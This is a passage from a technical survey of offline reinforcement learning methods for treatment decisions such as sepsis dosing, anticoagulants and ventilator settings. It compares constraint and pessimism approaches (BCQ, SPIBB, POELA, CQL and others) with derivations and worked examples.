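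On Atari games, discrete BCQ beat every other offline algorithm in the benchmark when trained on 10 million steps from one partly trained agent. It performed at least as well as that agent did without its deliberate random moves. The paper compares this result to robust imitation learning and acknowledges that only matching the behaviour policy is often unsatisfactory. Some of the benefit probably came from filtering out the random moves, which are rare in any given state and so tend to fall below the threshold.

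### Matching frequencies or staying within the support

BCQ either permits an action or forbids it. Another family of methods permits everything but charges the policy for departing from the clinicians' frequencies. For a single state, the policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement.

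The best policy has a simple closed form. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier $\nu$ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a \mid s)$ to zero:

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - \lambda - \nu = 0 .$$

Solving for the logarithm gives $Q(s,a)/\lambda$ minus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating turns this constant into a common factor, which the sum condition fixes:

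$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)} .$$

The objective is concave, so this is its maximum. Each action keeps its probability under the behaviour policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimated value. Applied to the constructed example, with $G$ standing in for $\pi_b$, the formula gives these probabilities:

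| Temperature $\lambda$ | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 25% | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 17% | 37% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

At a high temperature, the policy stays close to the clinicians' decisions and improves little on them. At a low temperature, the inflated estimate for dose 4 outweighs its small probability, so the policy favors that dose. The formula would exclude dose 4 at any temperature if $\pi_b$ were exactly 0 for it, but an estimated probability of 0.01 does not exclude it.

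KL-control, an algorithm in the Atari benchmark that researchers had developed for dialogue systems, builds the same penalty into its training targets. It replaces the maximum over next actions with a smoother function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. As a further precaution, it takes the lowest of several estimates from copies of the network with randomly dropped units. Discrete BCQ performed considerably better than KL-control on the benchmark.

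Kumar and colleagues objected to any matching of action frequencies. Suppose clinicians give one dose to 90 percent of patients and another to 10 percent, with correctly estimated values of 0.2 and 0.6. At a temperature of 0.2, the KL-regularised policy still gives the worse dose to about 55 percent of patients, although there is plenty of data on the better dose and always giving it would involve no extrapolation. The penalty is even less helpful when the behaviour policy is random. If that policy chooses among 25 actions with equal probability, all of them are within the support, but a policy that always chooses the same one has a divergence of $\log 25 \approx 3.2$ from it.

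Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), therefore aims to keep the policy inside the support but lets it choose freely there. A network proposes actions, and training raises their estimated value while keeping a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy below a limit. This measure uses average similarity to compare actions sampled from the learned policy with those sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. With few samples, it mainly detects whether both policies act in the same range. With many, it would also detect differences in how often they choose each action. BEAR also trains several value networks and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. It relies on continuous actions, which is one reason the Atari benchmark left it out. For a grid of 25 dose combinations, a BCQ threshold is the closest equivalent.

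### Learning values without querying unseen actions

BCQ must estimate which actions are in the support, and the quality of its targets depends on that estimate. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021, doesn't need this estimate. It computes its targets using only actions that clinicians took, giving more weight to the better ones.

The method trains a second function $V(s)$, the value of a state, alongside $Q(s,a)$. Ordinary regression of $V$ on the values of the recorded actions would give their average, which is the value of following the clinicians. Implicit Q-learning uses expectile regression instead, which weights errors in the two directions differently. With a setting $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 1, the two losses are

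$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\,\big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of records. If $\kappa = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is below the recorded action's value as when it is above, so $V$ moves up towards the best recorded actions.

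In the constructed example, the 1,000 patients received doses with values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. $V$ is the average over patients, 0.26, when $\kappa = 0.5$, and rises to about 0.45 when $\kappa = 0.9$ and about 0.63 when $\kappa = 0.99$. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 0.7, the highest value of any dose a patient received. The estimate of 0.9 for dose 4 cannot affect the result, because neither loss evaluates that dose.

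Training two functions, $Q$ and $V$, separates good decisions from lucky outcomes. If one patient in ten survives a bad treatment, an expectile taken directly over outcomes would give that survivor extra weight. The loss for $Q$ first averages over the outcomes of the same treatment, and the loss for $V$ then gives more weight to the better treatments.

The final policy is trained by weighted imitation, with each recorded action weighted by $\exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Since $V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it cancels, and the ideal result is the KL-regularised policy derived above. The policy from implicit Q-learning therefore still depends on how often clinicians chose each action, although its values no longer depend on untried actions. The method also offers little protection against rare actions that did occur, because a $\kappa$ close to 1 gives the most weight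 to the highest estimates, including those based on a few patients who happened to survive.

### Falling back on the clinicians' choice

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, a method that departs from an existing policy, the baseline, only where the data contain enough examples. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the learned policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded often enough. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not updating one estimate from another.

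With a minimum count of 100, doses 3 and 4 in the example have too few records to judge. The policy keeps dose 3 at the clinicians' rate of 5 percent, never gives dose 4, and gives dose 2 to the other 95 percent of patients. The training target uses the same mixture, $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.51$ before discounting. With a minimum count of 10, dose 3 has enough records, and every patient receives it. BCQ would either remove dose 3 or let the policy use it freely, whereas SPIBB can leave it at the clinicians' rate.

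The attraction is a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's real value is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4 V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \log \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(\pi_b)\big).$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute value, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the final bracket is the improvement predicted by a model fitted to the records. A higher minimum count reduces the possible loss but leaves the policy less room to improve.

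For the sepsis grid, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With 750 states, 25 actions, values between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95, $\delta = 0.05$ and a minimum count of 10, the first term is about 826, while the largest possible loss is 2. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up that replaces the hard cut-off with a softer one, used that minimum count in its experiments. Reducing the term to 0.1, or 5 percentage points of survival, would require a minimum count of about 680 million. Even a minimum of 10 is hard to meet with intensive care data. If each of the 17,083 admissions that Komorowski and colleagues used had 13 steps, the average count would be about 12 per state-action pair, and many pairs would fall below 10 because clinicians concentrate on a few doses per state.

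The practical evidence for SPIBB therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments 100,000 times on a small grid and on randomly generated decision processes, drawing new data each time. SPIBB did better than the existing algorithms on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. A variant can also lower the probability of a rare action that looks bad, but can never raise it above the baseline's. This variant lacks the guarantee, but in these experiments it was even safer and usually performed better.

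SPIBB assumes that the baseline policy is known, but in a hospital it has to be estimated from the records. SPIBB also relies on counts of how often each action was taken in each state, and with continuous patient measurements an exact state almost never recurs. The version for neural networks needs an artificial substitute for these counts, and the Atari benchmark paper gives this as a reason for not testing it.

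### Warfarin and heparin

Two studies have used discrete BCQ to choose doses of anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied warfarin, which reduces the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The data came from four randomised trials with 28,444 patients, who each made about 27 visits over some 600 days. At each visit the clinician could keep the dose, or raise or lower it by up to 10, 10 to 20, or more than 20 percent. The reward was 1 for each day on which the INR, a measure of clotting, was between 2 and 3, with values between visits estimated by linear interpolation.

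Because the gap between visits ranged from one day to three months, the researchers used a semi-Markov model, in which an action can last for $k$ days. The learning target is the discounted reward collected over those days plus $\gamma^k$ times the highest value among the permitted actions at the next visit. They compared this semi-Markov BCQ with a semi-Markov Double DQN that did not restrict actions. On held-out patients, the unrestricted method overestimated the recorded returns by nearly ten times as much as the restricted one.

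That comparison measures overestimation and doesn't show whether patients would benefit. The recorded returns reflect the clinicians' dosing, so a better policy would rightly have higher values. But better dosing can't easily explain a tenfold difference between two methods on the same data, so the restriction very probably removed a large error. In a separate simulated grid, where the researchers could run the policies, BCQ clearly outperformed the unrestricted methods with only 100 or 1,000 recorded steps. With 10,000 steps, the unrestricted methods at best matched it.

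The study also shows that the length of a time step can change which actions the restriction allows. When the researchers converted the records to daily steps, ordinary BCQ mostly recommended keeping the current dose, which now made up almost all the recorded actions. If clinicians keep the dose at 50 percent of visits and raise it at 30 percent, the ratio of "raise" to "keep" is 0.6. If visits are 23 days apart and every day in between counts as "keep", the ratio falls to about 0.013, so an increase fails almost any threshold even though the clinicians' decisions are the same.

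Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement*, applied discrete BCQ with a threshold of 0.3 to dosing heparin, an anticoagulant that hospitals give by infusion. They used 1,911 admissions from MIMIC-III, hourly steps and six dose levels. The reward was close to 1 when the patient's clotting time was between 60 and 100 seconds, and close to −1 otherwise. BCQ scored 3.48 on test data, compared with 0.14 for Double DQN and −2.47 for the clinicians.

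These scores are estimated from the records by giving more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's. Lim and colleagues also reported the best-performing agent from each algorithm's training, which tends to raise the reported scores. Their BCQ policy gave higher doses more often than the clinicians did, and the reward did not directly include bleeding, the main danger of too much heparin. A restriction applied separately at each step still lets the policy choose the upper end of the permitted range every time.

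### Eligible actions

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows that a policy can exploit missing data even without Q-values. Some methods search directly for the policy with the highest estimated return, using the same kind of reweighting as in the heparin study. If a patient died under treatment A, a policy that never chooses A for such patients gives that record a weight of 0. The death is then left out of the average, even though the treatment the policy chooses may be worse. In one of the paper's examples, no policy has a true value above 0, but a policy that avoids the action recorded in each unsuccessful case has an estimated value of 1.

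Their method, POELA, allows an action only if some patient in a nearby recorded state received it. "Nearby" means within a fixed distance $\delta$ in the space of measurements. The researchers rejected the simpler rule of consulting a fixed number of nearest neighbours, since even the nearest neighbours of an unusual patient might be very different from that patient.

They tested the method in a simulator of brain tumour growth under chemotherapy, with 30 monthly decisions to treat or not. They also trained policies on records of 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using the 25-action grid. In the simulator, random treatment scores 0 and the best policy trained online scores 100. The sepsis scores are estimated returns on a different scale.

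| Method | Simulator, incomplete state | Simulator, complete state | Sepsis, estimated from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 95.9 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| Minimum probability under the behaviour policy | 77.0 | 69.2 | 90.2 |
| BCQ | 13.6 | 82.7 | 25.6 |
| Existing practice | 68.1 | 68.1 | 81.1 |

Existing practice means a fixed nine-month schedule in the simulator and the clinicians' own decisions in the sepsis data. The simulator results are more trustworthy because the researchers ran each finished policy 1,000 times. These results show how much BCQ depends on the Markov assumption. With the incomplete state, the reweighted estimate overstated BCQ's real result by about 80 points and understated POELA's by about 1 point.

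The sepsis policies can only be evaluated from existing records. Few of those records match what POELA's policy would do, so its estimate is based on the equivalent of only 437 of the 2,995 test patients. POELA scored 19 points higher than the minimum-probability rule in the simulator but only 2 points higher on the sepsis records, where the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

### Restricting states as well as actions

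All the methods so far limit the actions a policy can take in a given state but do not limit the shift in states. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts states and actions together.

The method first trains a classifier, called a guardian, to judge whether a combination of patient state and treatment falls inside the recorded data. In the experiments, the guardian estimates the density of records around each combination and rejects combinations below a cut-off. A model of how patients respond then simulates whole courses of treatment. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that rarely reach rejected combinations, counting every step of treatment. Separate limits aim to keep blood oxygen saturation at or above 92 percent and urine output at or above 0.5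 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

The data were 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, with continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor and a reward that rises as the SOFA score falls. The policy's doses matched those of clinicians in almost no decisions without the guardian and in 55 percent with it, counting similar doses as matches. Estimated mortality with the guardian was 1.38 percent, compared with 6.32 percent for standard care.

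Yan and colleagues estimated the mortality figure with a simulator they built from the same records. The simulator predicts a patient's next state from similar recorded cases, and the policy learned its treatments in a simulator of the same kind. If the simulator makes a treatment look too effective, the policy can learn to favor that treatment, and the evaluation will repeat the error. The result is best read as evidence that the guardian keeps simulated patients close to the recorded ones, and it is only weak evidence that fewer real patients would die.

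Yan and colleagues also added the guardian to conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of poorly supported actions instead of forbidding them. Concordance rose from 79 to 91 percent, but estimated mortality rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, so staying closer to the data evidently does not always improve the estimated outcome. The paper's proofs that a policy stays within the support apply to a different, polynomial-based classifier, which the researchers replaced in the experiments because it was too slow on large data sets.

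### Misjudged probabilities and useful rare treatments

BCQ and the minimum-probability rule depend on an estimate of what clinicians would have done. The records usually show only one decision for a detailed patient state, so the probabilities of the alternatives must be estimated by a model that generalises from other patients. Liu and colleagues found that such a model can predict clinicians' choices well and still be a poor basis for restricting the policy, because it may overestimate the probability of untried actions or underestimate that of plausible ones. For one sepsis patient, the actions permitted by a probability threshold differed considerably from those permitted by their own method, and neither method was consistently stricter.

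The choice of behaviour model also affects the evaluation. POELA's estimated return on the sepsis data was 92.3 when the researchers estimated the probabilities of the clinicians' actions from the 100 nearest patients, 86.4 when they used a neural network, and 88.8 when they used a network that also took the patient's history into account.

A relative threshold can exclude a treatment that has enough data to evaluate, even when the action probabilities are exact. Suppose clinicians give a common drug to 80 percent of patients in some state and a rare one to 1 percent. In a database of 100,000 such patients, 1,000 received the rare drug, enough to estimate their survival rate to within a few percentage points. BCQ with a threshold of 0.3 would discard the rare drug because the ratio of its probability to the common drug's is 0.0125. In another state with just 10 patients, a treatment that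 three received may pass the same threshold. SPIBB's minimum count would handle both cases better, but it needs reliable counts. None of these rules tests whether a common treatment is effective, so the learned policy can still choose a treatment that clinicians often give by mistake.

Lowering the threshold readmits the useful rare drug, but it also readmits actions to which the behaviour model mistakenly gives some probability. In the dose example, the network gave dose 4 a ratio of 0.02 although nobody had received it. Any threshold low enough to admit a drug with a ratio of 0.0125 would also admit dose 4.

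## Lowering the values of poorly supported actions

Pessimism keeps every action in the comparison, unlike a frequency threshold, which excludes rarely tried ones. It lowers the estimated values of actions with little data, so a rarely tried action is chosen only if it still ranks first after the deduction.

### The lower confidence bound

For a single state, the simplest pessimistic estimate is the lower confidence bound

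$$\underline{Q}(a) = \hat Q(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of patients who received action $a$. The square root appears because the typical error of an average over $N$ independent outcomes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The constant $c$ sets the level of caution. For five doses and returns between −1 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives $c \approx 3.26$ if all the estimates are to lie within $c/\sqrt{N(a)}$ of the truth with 95 percent probability.

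The table shows this applied to the constructed dose example. The last column shows the results with four times as many patients and the same shares and estimates.

| Dose | Patients | Estimate | Deduction | Lower bound | Lower bound, 4,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
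| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | unlimited | −1 | −1 |

Dose 4 drops to the lowest possible value because nobody received it. Dose 2 has a slightly higher value than dose 3 with 1,000 patients, but a lower one with 4,000. A BCQ threshold would permit the same doses in both cases because the share of patients receiving each dose is the same.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Write $q(a)$ for the true value and $b(a)$ for the deduction, and suppose that every estimate is within $b(a)$ of the truth. If $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound and $a^*$ is truly the best action, then

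$$q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; q(a^*) - 2\,b(a^*).$$

The loss is therefore at most $2c/\sqrt{N(a^*)}$, which depends only on how many patients received the best action. If the policy instead took the action with the highest estimate, the same reasoning would bound the loss by $b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$, which is unbounded when nobody received the chosen action.

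Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimate at step $h$. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which an estimate falls short of its correct target, meaning the target that the true rewards and transition probabilities would give with the next step's estimates. The loss of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

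$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big] \;-\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The sum over the learned policy's actions is the dangerous one. It makes the loss large when a course of treatment with few records happened to go well and the policy adopted it, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. The second sum can then only reduce the loss, and what remains is

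$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2 \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

This average runs over the states and actions that the best policy would produce, so poor data on other treatments no longer matter. Jin and colleagues call the remaining loss intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no algorithm can eliminate it. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

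The theorem assumes that the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors and that the data are "compliant" with the decision process. Data are compliant if, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state follow the same probabilities that would apply under the learned policy. Clinicians can choose treatments in any way, even adversarially, and don't have to explore. Compliance fails if clinicians gave a treatment mainly to patients who were sicker in ways that the record leaves out. More records would then shrink the penalty without reducing the error.

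### How well the data cover a good policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express coverage as a single number,

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{*}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy would produce a state-action pair and $d^{D}(s,a)$ is how often the pair occurs in the records. If clinicians already follow the best policy, $C^* = 1$. If dose 3 is truly best in the example, $C^* = 1/0.05 = 20$, and if dose 4 were best it would be infinite. The concentrability coefficient $C(\Pi)$ from the earlier error bound covers every policy in a set, so one absurd policy can make it infinite. $C^*$ concerns only the policy one hopes to find, or any other good policy put in its place.

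For a single state, the loss under the lower confidence bound is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 patients and $C^* = 20$, $N/C^*$ is 50, the number who received dose 3, so this agrees with the bound derived above. For a decision process with $S$ states, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^4 N} \;\text{ if } C^* < 1 + \tfrac{1}{N}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

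Ten times as much data therefore cuts the bound by a factor of ten when the records come almost entirely from the best policy, but only by a factor of about three in other cases. The bound is too loose to be useful for the sepsis grid. With 750 states, a discount factor of 0.95, $C^* = 20$ and about 222,000 recorded steps, the second expression is about 465, while the largest possible loss for rewards between 0 and 1 is 20. The theory is much more useful for identifying which data matter than for certifying a particular policy.

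Pessimism is also not always the best rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when there is a single state and the best action makes up more than half of the records, the loss from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with $N$, far faster than the loss from the lower confidence bound. Relying on this rule requires knowing in advance that the most common action is best. With at least two kinds of patient and one decision per patient, the lower confidence bound is optimal at every level of coverage, and at $C^* = 1$ it matches behaviour cloning.

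### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs no counts, so it also works with continuous patient measurements. It adds a penalty to the training loss. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

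Here $y(s,a)$ is the ordinary training target, $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy as observed in the records, and $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the distribution of actions to be penalised. The first expectation lowers the values of actions that $\mu$ favours, and the second raises the values of actions that clinicians took. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of both.

In a table, each value can be adjusted separately, so the minimum is easy to find. The terms that involve one pair $(s,a)$ are, up to a common factor for the state,

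$$\alpha\big(\mu(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big)\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac12\, \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero and dividing by $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

An action's value falls if $\mu$ gives it a higher probability than clinicians did, and rises if $\mu$ gives it a lower one. The rise is at most $\alpha$, but the fall grows without limit as $\pi_b$ approaches 0. If an action has no records, the squared error disappears and only the term that lowers its value remains, so the formula doesn't apply and the value falls indefinitely. In a neural network, shared parameters and finite training time stop the fall at a point that the theory doesn't determine.

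The next table shows one update for the constructed example, with $\mu$ giving each of the five doses a probability of 0.2.

| Dose | Share of patients | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −2.30 |

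At $\alpha = 0.05$ the policy still chooses dose 3, which is a mistake if the 50 patients who received it did well by chance. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it chooses dose 2. At $\alpha = 1$ it chooses dose 0, the most common and least effective of the four, although 200 patients provide good evidence for dose 2. The estimated value of dose 3 is then −2.30, which is lower than the value of certain death.

Unlike the lower confidence bound, this deduction depends on an action's share of the records rather than its count. With the same share and the same $\alpha$, dose 3 loses as much with a million patients as with 1,000. Kumar and colleagues note, however, that the $\alpha$ their theory requires shrinks as data accumulate.

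### What CQL's lower bound covers

Dose 0 rose from 0.10 to 0.70 in the last column, so CQL's values are clearly not lower bounds for every action. The guarantee concerns the average value of a policy. If $\mu$ equals the learned policy $\pi$, the average deduction in a state is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

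It is zero only where the two policies agree. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a simpler loss, without the term that raises the values of recorded actions. This loss subtracts $\alpha\,\mu/\pi_b$ from each value, which gives a looser lower bound that holds for every action. They prefer the tighter version because choosing and improving a policy requires only the policy's value. However, a clinician who saw CQL's values for individual actions could not treat each one as a cautious estimate.

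Because the records are a finite sample, the deduction must also exceed the sampling error in the targets. If $\alpha$ is too small, the estimated value can still exceed the true value. The required $\alpha$ grows without limit as the learned policy approaches the clinicians' policy, because the deduction shrinks to zero while the sampling error remains. The theorem covers only states that occur in the records.

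When $\alpha$ is too large, the error accumulates through bootstrapping, because each target includes the lowered value of the next step. If the policy's value is lowered by 0.1 at each of 18 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the first step's value ends up about 1.65 too low. An error of that size could put the value of a treatment with a good chance of success below that of certain death. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce excessive pessimism by computing targets over several recorded steps, which moves the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. They report clear gains over single-step methods on simulated benchmarks. Another approach is to resample the records so that rare actions appear more often in training.

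In practice, $\mu$ changes during training. Kumar and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest average estimated value, plus a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. By the same calculation as for the KL-regularised policy, the answer is $\mu(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q(s,a)$, and the penalty becomes

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

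As in KL-control, the logarithm of the sum acts as a smooth maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the one the clinician took. The expression in brackets is also the loss that behaviour cloning minimises if a softmax converts the Q-values into predicted probabilities. CQL therefore minimises the ordinary Q-learning loss plus $\alpha$ times the behaviour cloning loss, using the same Q-values in both.

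The exponential makes the method sensitive to the scale of the rewards. With returns between −1 and 1, the five estimates in the example give the doses probabilities of 13 to 29 percent, so the penalty is spread across all of them. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, as in the AI Clinician, nearly all of the penalty falls on dose 4. A value of $\alpha$ that works in one study is therefore little help in choosing $\alpha$ for another with a different reward.

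### Disagreement between networks and uncertain models

Ensemble methods estimate uncertainty by training several critic networks on the same records. Where data are plentiful, the networks should agree, and where data are scarce, their different starting parameters should lead them to different values. Zhang and colleagues use the two critics that most algorithms already have and form the lower bound

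$$\frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} - \beta\, \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}.$$

They set $\beta = 1$ in all their experiments, so the bound equals the lower of the two estimates. This is the rule clipped double Q-learning uses, and it helps just as little with dose 4, where both critics make much the same error.

The ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), which An, Moon and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this by training more critics and adding a loss that makes them respond differently to changes in the action. The extra disagreement comes partly from the loss, so its size depends on a setting that must be tuned. The loss can also fail to cover some treatments, because it uses the slope of the value as the action changes, and a choice between two modes of a machine has no slope.

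MOPO, a model-based method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, applies the penalty earlier, to the reward. It learns several models that predict a patient's next state and reward, generates artificial experience from them, and trains a policy on the reward $\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts. But a well-studied treatment to which patients respond very differently also has a large standard deviation, and would be penalized needlessly. For an untried dose, all the models may extrapolate to the same wrong response with small standard deviations, which would make the penalty too small. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite evidence that model-based methods do better on randomly collected data, while methods that restrict the policy do better on nearly expert data, which hospital records probably resemble more.

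### Ventilator settings

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied CQL to mechanical ventilation. Their system, DeepVent, takes 36 measurements every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation in MIMIC-III. It chooses one of seven ranges for each of three settings, which makes 343 actions:

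- tidal volume, the volume of each breath relative to ideal body weight;
- PEEP, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out;
- FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied.

The final reward was +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 if not. One version added small rewards at each step for changes in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient is from the healthy range. The printed formula rewards a rising score, which would mean a sicker patient, but this is presumably a misprint. Kondrup and colleagues built DeepVent on their Double DQN baseline, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of the conservative penalty. They chose $\alpha = 0.1$ from five values between 0.05 and 2.

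Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new network on the records to predict the value of a fixed policy. It estimated average values at the start of ventilation of 0.572 for behaviour cloning, 0.729 for DeepVent without the intermediate reward and 0.743 with it. The physicians' average, 0.502, came directly from the recorded outcomes.

If we ignore discounting, these last two values mean that DeepVent would raise survival from about 75 to 87 percent. Halving mortality by adjusting three ventilator settings would be remarkable, which is a reason to treat the figures with caution. Cloning scored 0.07 higher than the physicians it imitates. Some of that difference may be a real benefit of ignoring unusual decisions, but some may come from FQE overestimating values, which would affect DeepVent's score too.

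The most informative part of the study compares the estimates with the highest possible return, which is 1. Any average estimate above 1 must therefore be too high. Double DQN's estimates were above 1 for ordinary patients, and higher still for the roughly 25 percent of patients with at least one extreme measurement at the start of ventilation. DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1 for both groups and differed little between them.

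Double DQN's estimate is above 1, which proves overestimation, but DeepVent's estimate of 0.743 could also be well above the real value. Some patients die under any settings, so the best achievable average is itself below 1. The estimates came from FQE, not from the agents' own Q-values, so they show that FQE breaks down when evaluating Double DQN's choices, which is consistent with those choices being out-of-distribution. The paper's "out-of-distribution" group consists of unusual patients, so it tests unfamiliar states more directly than unfamiliar treatments.

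The recommended settings support the same explanation. Double DQN often recommended tidal volumes above 15 millilitres per kilogram, although 4 to 8 is usual and high volumes can injure the lungs. It also recommended PEEP levels that physicians rarely used. DeepVent mostly recommended volumes of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram and low PEEP, as physicians did. The penalty evidently removed dangerous recommendations. But it is designed to favour choices like those of physicians, so this similarity doesn't show whether DeepVent would improve on their care.

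### Estimated value and distance from the data

*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of handling unfamiliar actions on the same task. It combined three databases from Europe and the United States, with 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. The reward favoured days off the ventilator and measurements within safe ranges. Each action consisted of six settings, some continuous and one a choice between two modes of ventilation.

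Dividing the continuous settings into ranges produced 26,880 combinations, of which only 1,870 occurred in the data. The researchers removed the rest before applying CQL because they thought an algorithm might overestimate unseen combinations and choose them despite the penalty. For implicit Q-learning (IQL) and EDAC, they combined the continuous settings and the categorical one into a "hybrid" action.

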